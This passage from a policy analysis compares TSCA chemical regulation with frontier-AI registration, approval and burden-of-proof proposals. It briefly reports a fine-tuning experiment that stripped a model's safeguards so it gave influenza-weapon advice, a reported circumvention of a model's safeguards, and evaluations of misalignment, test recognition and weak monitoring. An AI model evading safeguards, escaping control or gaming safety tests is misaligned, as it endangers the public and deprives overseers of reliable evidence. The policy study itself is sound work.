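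Company thresholds also have gaps. The bill requires a company to register only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not have to register. It would still have to publish a report on each frontier model it released and notify the government of serious incidents, because those duties apply to every frontier developer.

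Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and House leaders referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. If passed, it would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

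### When the notice is due

TSCA requires notice before manufacture but not before small-scale research. That line is unclear for AI because training a model is in some ways both research and manufacture.

McKernon and colleagues considered requiring notice before training. Earlier notice would give regulators more time, but developers could not yet report the model's abilities or the final amount of computation used to train it, and they never release many of the models they train. They chose public deployment as the deadline because it exposes a model to far more people, including people who will try to misuse it. They admit that a model can do harm earlier, for example if it escapes control during testing or someone steals its weights, and they think governments should eventually look at models in development. Their recommendation sets no minimum time between registration and release,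 so a developer could do both on the same day.

| Rule | What triggers it | When the developer must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA premanufacture notice | Chemical not on the Inventory | At least 90 days before manufacture | In force |
| McKernon and colleagues' registry | 10²⁶ operations, or another threshold | Before public deployment | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | In force |
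| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Before or at deployment | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Before or at deployment | Takes effect January 2027 |
| June 2026 US executive order | Classified test of cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER bill | 10²⁶ operations | Before or at deployment | Not passed |

The EU rule can require the earliest notice. Developers plan the computation for a large training run in advance, so they may know well before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. China's rules, as McKernon and colleagues described them in 2024, instead gave developers of certain algorithms ten days after publication to register.

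California and the FRONTIER bill require developers to publish a report instead of filing one with an agency in advance. The report can appear on release day, so regulators get no time to review it first. Both would partly make up for this by requiring the largest developers to send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a company's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it.

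The June order provides for early government access but sets no minimum period for it. A May draft would have allowed 90 days, the same as a TSCA review, but the president decided not to sign it and the final order cut the period to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is the maximum, and the period ends when the model is released to "other trusted partners", which may happen before the public release. The order gives officials no power to delay a model if they find a problem. As Just Security argues, the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory clearance without statutory authority, and the order cites none.

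### What developers must file

McKernon and colleagues ask for information that developers already have. A filing would describe the model's size, computation, training data, architecture and functions, the hardware and security around it, any evaluation results, and the developer's plans for monitoring it after release. They want to keep the burden low, partly because they expect AI companies to lobby against a heavier one.

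TSCA also required firms to submit only existing data, which gave them a reason not to test. An AI rule with the same limit could create the same incentive, because a developer that never tests whether its model can help with a cyberattack has no bad result to report. Frontier developers run many such tests voluntarily, unlike most chemical firms in 1979, but the rule would not stop them from running fewer.

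California's law and the FRONTIER bill deal with this indirectly. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the results for each new model. The developer still chooses the tests, although the bill would let Commerce set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework and must report only assessments they carried out under one, so they may have nothing to report.

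The FRONTIER bill would also require every large developer to undergo an annual outside audit, and the very largest to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. King praises this design in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon go out of date.

The EU's rules are stricter. A developer's notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, but the AI Act separately requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. Europe's early rules on new chemicals were stricter than TSCA in the same way.

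Under the June order, the government can examine the model itself, whereas EPA received only a file about a chemical and usually had to predict what the file left out. Officials can run tests that the developer skipped, provided they have the staff and know what to look for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute.

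### Models already released

McKernon and colleagues would set the threshold just above existing models, which would grandfather all of them. They argue that those models had not caused major harm and that registering them would create retroactive work. This exemption is easier to justify than the one Congress gave existing chemicals. A grandfathered model soon matters less because AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas a solvent can stay in use for decades.

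Open-weight models are an exception because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded, and anyone can go on improving those copies for years. A drafter who exempts existing models should therefore think hardest about open-weight models.

The EU AI Act gives older models a grace period instead of a permanent exemption. Developers that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. California requires no report on an older model unless the developer substantially modifies it. The FRONTIER bill has the same rule for reports, but it would require a large developer's risk framework to cover all of its frontier models, old and new. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend a model, before or after release, if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

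The Trump administration acted against released models without any such law. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

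Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the government made its decision because someone, apparently Amazon, had found a way around the model's safeguards. It criticized the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether export law covered the case. In May 2025, the same administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

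Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Under TSCA, EPA at least knew what it had to prove before restricting an existing chemical, even if that was too hard to prove. A notification rule that includes no power to restrict leaves officials to improvise when a filing, or a phone call from another company, alarms them.

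### Secrecy and staff

GAO reported in 2005 that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained information that firms claimed was confidential. At the time, EPA could not share this information even with state officials, which made its decisions hard for outsiders to check.

McKernon and colleagues would also keep sensitive parts of their registry confidential. They want to protect trade secrets, and they worry that details of training methods could help reckless developers or speed up a race between companies. The FRONTIER bill would instead make publication the default. A developer could redact its report to protect trade secrets or security, but would have to explain each redaction publicly and send Commerce the full version. That seems a better default than TSCA's, because readers could at least see what kind of information is missing.

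Even the threshold is secret under the June order. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials treat all companies the same.

Guha and colleagues identify the volume of filings, evasion, and coordination between agencies as practical problems with registration. On evasion, they cite a sample in which almost 55% of clinical trials broke reporting rules. McKernon and colleagues propose setting fines as a share of a company's turnover and requiring business customers to check that a model is registered before using it. TSCA similarly makes it illegal to use a chemical commercially if the user has reason to know that its maker skipped the notice. A frontier developer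 would struggle to hide a popular product, but it could more easily understate a model's computation or present a new model as a minor update, and customers would have no way to notice.

Coordination is already difficult because the June order directs three departments to design the voluntary framework in consultation with three other offices.

Before 2016, EPA received nearly 1,100 premanufacture notices a year. A registry of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would receive far fewer. But EPA could settle most notices with a quick screening, while every frontier model might need a detailed review by specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

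The FRONTIER bill would give its new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules and would also require the Under Secretary to review every incident report that developers submit. Its reporting section does not require anyone to read the reports that developers publish when they release a model. The bill's registration fee would pay only for running the list of developers, so reading reports would need other funding. A separate bill would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorize funding for it. A House committee approved that bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

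## Who should have to prove what before an AI model is released

"Burden of proof" covers three questions that a drafter can answer separately: who has to produce the evidence, how strong it has to be, and what the law allows if the evidence is still inconclusive at the deadline. In 2016, for example, Congress reversed TSCA's default outcome for inconclusive cases without requiring firms to run new tests before filing.

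Congress was also vague about how strong the evidence must be. In practice, as Engler (2026) told the Senate in March, EPA finds that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk if it identifies more than a low hazard to health or the environment. A regulator that applied the same test to frontier models, which Engler did not discuss, would probably never clear one, because any model that is good at programming is also of some use to hackers.

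### One inconclusive trial under three rules

Suppose a regulator is on the last day of its review of a new AI model. In its notice, the developer reported a trial of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Sixty novices attempted a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step of the work. Of the 30 who could use the model, nine succeeded, compared with five of the 30 who had only the internet. The model seems to raise the success rate by 13 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points lower to 34 points higher, so the model may give no help or a great deal.

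This evidence would not be enough for a regulator to show that the model was dangerous or for a developer to show that it was harmless. Whether the model can be released therefore depends on the default that applies when neither has been shown.

| Rule | Who must produce evidence | What happens on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 1976-style | The regulator, apart from tests the developer has already run | The developer may release the model |
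| 2016-style | The developer, if the regulator orders tests | The model waits until the regulator makes a finding |
| "No data, no market" | The developer | The developer cannot release the model until it supplies adequate evidence |

Under a rule modeled on the 1976 Act, the regulator could have proposed an order earlier in the review because the model may be dangerous. But EPA had to propose such an order at least 45 days before the review period ended, and a regulator with the same deadline would have missed it.

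Under the 2016-style rule, the regulator can find the information insufficient and issue an order banning or limiting the model. The regulator might let the developer sell to vetted laboratories while running a larger trial. But the developer can't release anything until the regulator acts, and EPA's record suggests the wait could be long.

REACH, the EU's chemicals law, follows the principle of "no data, no market". The blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* explains that companies must collect a standard set of data and demonstrate that their substances are safe. Companies that register the same substance share data and costs, partly to avoid repeating animal tests. The post suggests similar duties for well-defined uses of AI, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed methods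 and share the cost. The post presents this as a thought experiment and does not extend the principle to general-purpose models.

A drafter who borrowed the principle would have to decide whether an inconclusive trial counts as data. The developer in the example has complied if the law requires only a completed trial, but must run another if the law requires one large enough to give an answer. With four times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 24 points, which would be fairly good evidence that the model helps.

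### The case for putting the burden on developers

Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* for oversight that begins while a developer is still building a model. They open with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers asked a Meta model, trained at an estimated cost of $5 million, to help them acquire the 1918 influenza virus so they could release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on fine-tuning that removed its safeguards, and it gave them step-by-step advice.

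Arbel and colleagues concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but they argue more broadly that AI systems surprise even their developers, cost little to copy and increasingly act on their own. They favor precaution because nobody can be certain of the benefits or the harms, and some of the possible harms are catastrophic.

The experiment is a good reason to test a model with its safeguards removed if the developer plans to publish the weights. It is weaker support for a general approval rule, because a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse to fine-tune the model for such a purpose.

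A more general reason to put the burden on developers is that it gives them an incentive to test, whereas TSCA gave chemical firms an incentive not to. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto, which is how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. A regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for itself, so companies test more than they otherwise would. They also want a good reputation with the regulator because they will need its approval for future products. Both incentives should be strong for AI companies, which release new models every few months.

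The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits the FDA with much of what we know about how drugs work, because companies had to do the research to enter the market. It also finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) also draws on the FDA in its recommendations for each layer of the AI supply chain.

The most detailed scheme is *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. It would apply to any model above a large computation threshold:

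1. Before training, the developer describes the model, forecasts its abilities and shows that agreed security measures are in place. It may not start until the regulator authorizes the training.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
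4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document setting out where and how the developer may deploy it, along with continuing safety duties.

This scheme has an advantage over TSCA because the two sides agree on what counts as adequate evidence before either knows the result. In the hypothetical case, they would have settled the size of the trial months earlier. But the regulator must be able to write the list. *Certified Safe* names this as one of five main obstacles, along with designing reliable experiments, catching unauthorized use inside the company, choosing a threshold that leaves out safe models, and keeping the overhead low.

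US drug law took time to become this strict. In 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. Congress did not extend the period to 180 days or require clinical trials of safety and effectiveness until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

### Why drug-style approval may not fit

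Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would work for frontier AI. Drug approval depends on several conditions:

- The regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company responsible for it.
- Companies and regulators know most of what can go wrong, and have statistical methods for measuring how likely it is.
- The regulator can see whether a company has run a test.
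- Companies have difficulty developing and selling a product in secret.

Liver damage from drugs is an example of a measurable risk. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have studied the problem for decades and regulators know what to look for. Frontier AI has no equivalent body of evidence for its worst risks. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the product is hard to define, that many companies may take part in building and using a model, and that harms may spread from one place to another.

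They recommend experimenting with other rules and improving tests first, but they do not reject approval. They make no judgment about whether it is the best policy even for drugs. They also suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, which favors using it for AI.

Another group would regulate what people do with AI instead of the models. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules target use cases and impact. AI Now argues that a regulator can check whether a medical AI product is safe and effective, but that it may be impossible to list in advance every harm a general-purpose model could cause.

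The argument for regulating uses is persuasive for a hospital's diagnostic tool, because the hospital is easy to identify and doctors can measure whether the tool works. Regulating uses does little in the invented case, because making a biological weapon is already a crime and someone who plans to do it will not apply for a permit. Rules on uses and rules on models therefore deal with different dangers, and a government can have both.

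*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Under such a rule, a company might have to justify its safety practices as a whole, which would avoid arguments about when a model counts as new. But a company with good general practices can still produce a dangerous model.

Opponents of licensing mainly object to its cost. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing a "recipe for technological stagnation". Carpenter and Ezell say most of the cost of approval comes from the required experiments, not the regulator's decision. That cost would matter less to a company that spends billions on its models than to a small one, so setting a high threshold for requiring a license would answer part of the objection, but it would not reduce the cost of delay.

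### A draft that puts the burden on the government

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. It would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

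According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would give no deference to Commerce or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft bill doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm of releasing the model.

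This burden is heavier than the one EPA had in 1976. EPA had to go to court only if the firm objected to its order, and it had to show only that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. In the hypothetical case, Commerce would almost certainly lose, because a study that can't rule out that the model gave no help does not show that an attack is imminent.

Anthropic has reason to want protection from officials after the forced withdrawal of its two models in June. Requiring a court hearing first would guard against a repeat, but so would a short suspension followed soon by a hearing, and the public would be less exposed in the meantime. Critics said the draft's wording on state laws could stop states from blocking dangerous models, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite it.

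### Who chooses the assumptions

Few writers on AI discuss TSCA by name, and most compare AI with drugs, aircraft or REACH. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* is an exception, but it mentions the act only in passing, in connection with a proposal to weaken the methods behind EPA's chemical rules. It is mainly about how regulators estimate risks they cannot measure directly.

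The essay concludes from a long argument about radiation that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". Scientists can measure the cancer risk from high doses but have to assume the risk from low ones. US regulators have assumed since the 1950s that any dose adds some risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt limits based on a safe threshold, without citing new evidence. EPA's changing assumption about whether workers wear protective equipment had a similar effect on chemical reviews.

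An AI rule would need such assumptions too. The novices in the invented trial might get very little help from a model that refuses dangerous questions and a lot from the same model with its refusals removed. If the law does not say which version to test, the developer can choose the one that makes the model look safer.

The essay recommends a division of labor from the Red Book, a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report. Under this division, scientists estimate how large a risk is and how sure they are, and officials separately decide whether to accept it. This would make it harder for a company or a government to present a decision to accept a risk as a scientific finding, though it would not end disputes over assumptions.

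### If no test can show that a model is safe

The most serious objection to a strict burden on developers is that nobody knows how to meet it, so a law that required proof of safety would in effect be a ban. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. Guha and colleagues raise a similar problem with disclosure rules, which may require information that nobody can collect.

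Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model did so well that the results could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged it likely that the model couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend. This judgment is useful, but it depends on the trend continuing.

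The best evidence of what a developer can now show comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and METR's reviews of it. The August report divides the argument for safety into numbered claims, most of which estimate in words how likely or how large a danger is. One claim is that severe misalignment across many situations, unnoticed by Anthropic, is "very unlikely", but two of the four arguments for that claim support only "somewhat unlikely". The report also lists weaknesses in its argument, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

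Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

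Anthropic might well have met a legal standard that required the risk to be low, but it would probably have failed one that required it to demonstrate this. METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence on automated AI research also support this view. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

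The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

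Anthropic once imposed something close to a strict burden of proof on itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's charge that the company's revised safety policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, regardless of what its competitors did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A legislature that wrote the same promise into law would probably face similar pressure to relax it.

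### Asking for less than full proof

A law can put the burden of proof on developers without requiring them to prove complete safety, and it could require stronger evidence where more is at stake. AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do* suggests that a regulator could adjust its requirements to the setting in which people will use a system, as the FDA does for drugs. A developer might only have to show that a modest update is no more dangerous than the model it replaces, while the regulator might require large trials and outside reviewers for a model that could do a virologist's work.

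A regulator could also allow a limited release while the developer gathers evidence. In the invented case, it could permit sales to vetted customers, require the model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, forbid publishing the weights, and end the permission after six months unless the developer finishes a larger trial. EPA's orders for the two semiconductor chemicals work similarly. Interim limits also need supporting evidence, as the lawsuit over those orders illustrates.

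The least demanding option is to require developers to run specified tests and report the results, whether or not they have to prove anything with them. This would remove the main incentive TSCA gave firms to stay ignorant. It also fits Cotra's view that the immediate need is to produce much more evidence and make it public so that outside scientists can judge it. Cotra thinks verifying companies' safety claims can come later, because the current claims are too vague to check.

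Someone independent has to check those tests. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the government but could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that they would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price. If so, even a strict testing duty would produce weak evidence.

### Where chemicals and models differ

An AI model can change after approval, unlike a chemical, whose fixed structure means that a test of one sample applies to the next. The forever-chemicals essay notes that even small changes can alter how safe a model is, and the $200 fine-tuning experiment is an extreme case. Approval therefore has to apply to a particular version, with safeguards and conditions of use attached, and the law has to specify which changes require a new review.

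Regulators also can't recall downloaded model weights the way they can recall a drug. After the 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons that remained. Thousands of people can copy published weights, so regulators have good reason to demand the most evidence before a developer publishes them. They can require less for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it or switch it off if problems appear.

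A model can also do harm before release. In its report, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from use inside the company, where staff may give a model access to important systems. TSCA allows small-scale research without a notice on the assumption that a laboratory can contain the danger. That assumption is weaker for a system that can act over a network, so *Certified Safe* proposes starting oversight before training.

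Because there are few frontier developers, an AI regulator could give each model more attention than EPA can give a chemical. But EPA can predict a new chemical's effects from data on thousands of others already tested, while an AI regulator would have only a few earlier models to learn from, most of them less capable than the one under review.

AI models produce text and images, so restricting them can raise free-speech questions that restricting industrial chemicals does not. AI Now suggests that a US rule might be safer under the First Amendment if it controlled the sale of a product instead of its marketing. That would leave the question open for a developer that gives its model weights away. A rule aimed at misinformation would probably be harder to defend than one aimed at help with weapons or cyberattacks, because it would require the government to judge what a model may say about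 public affairs.
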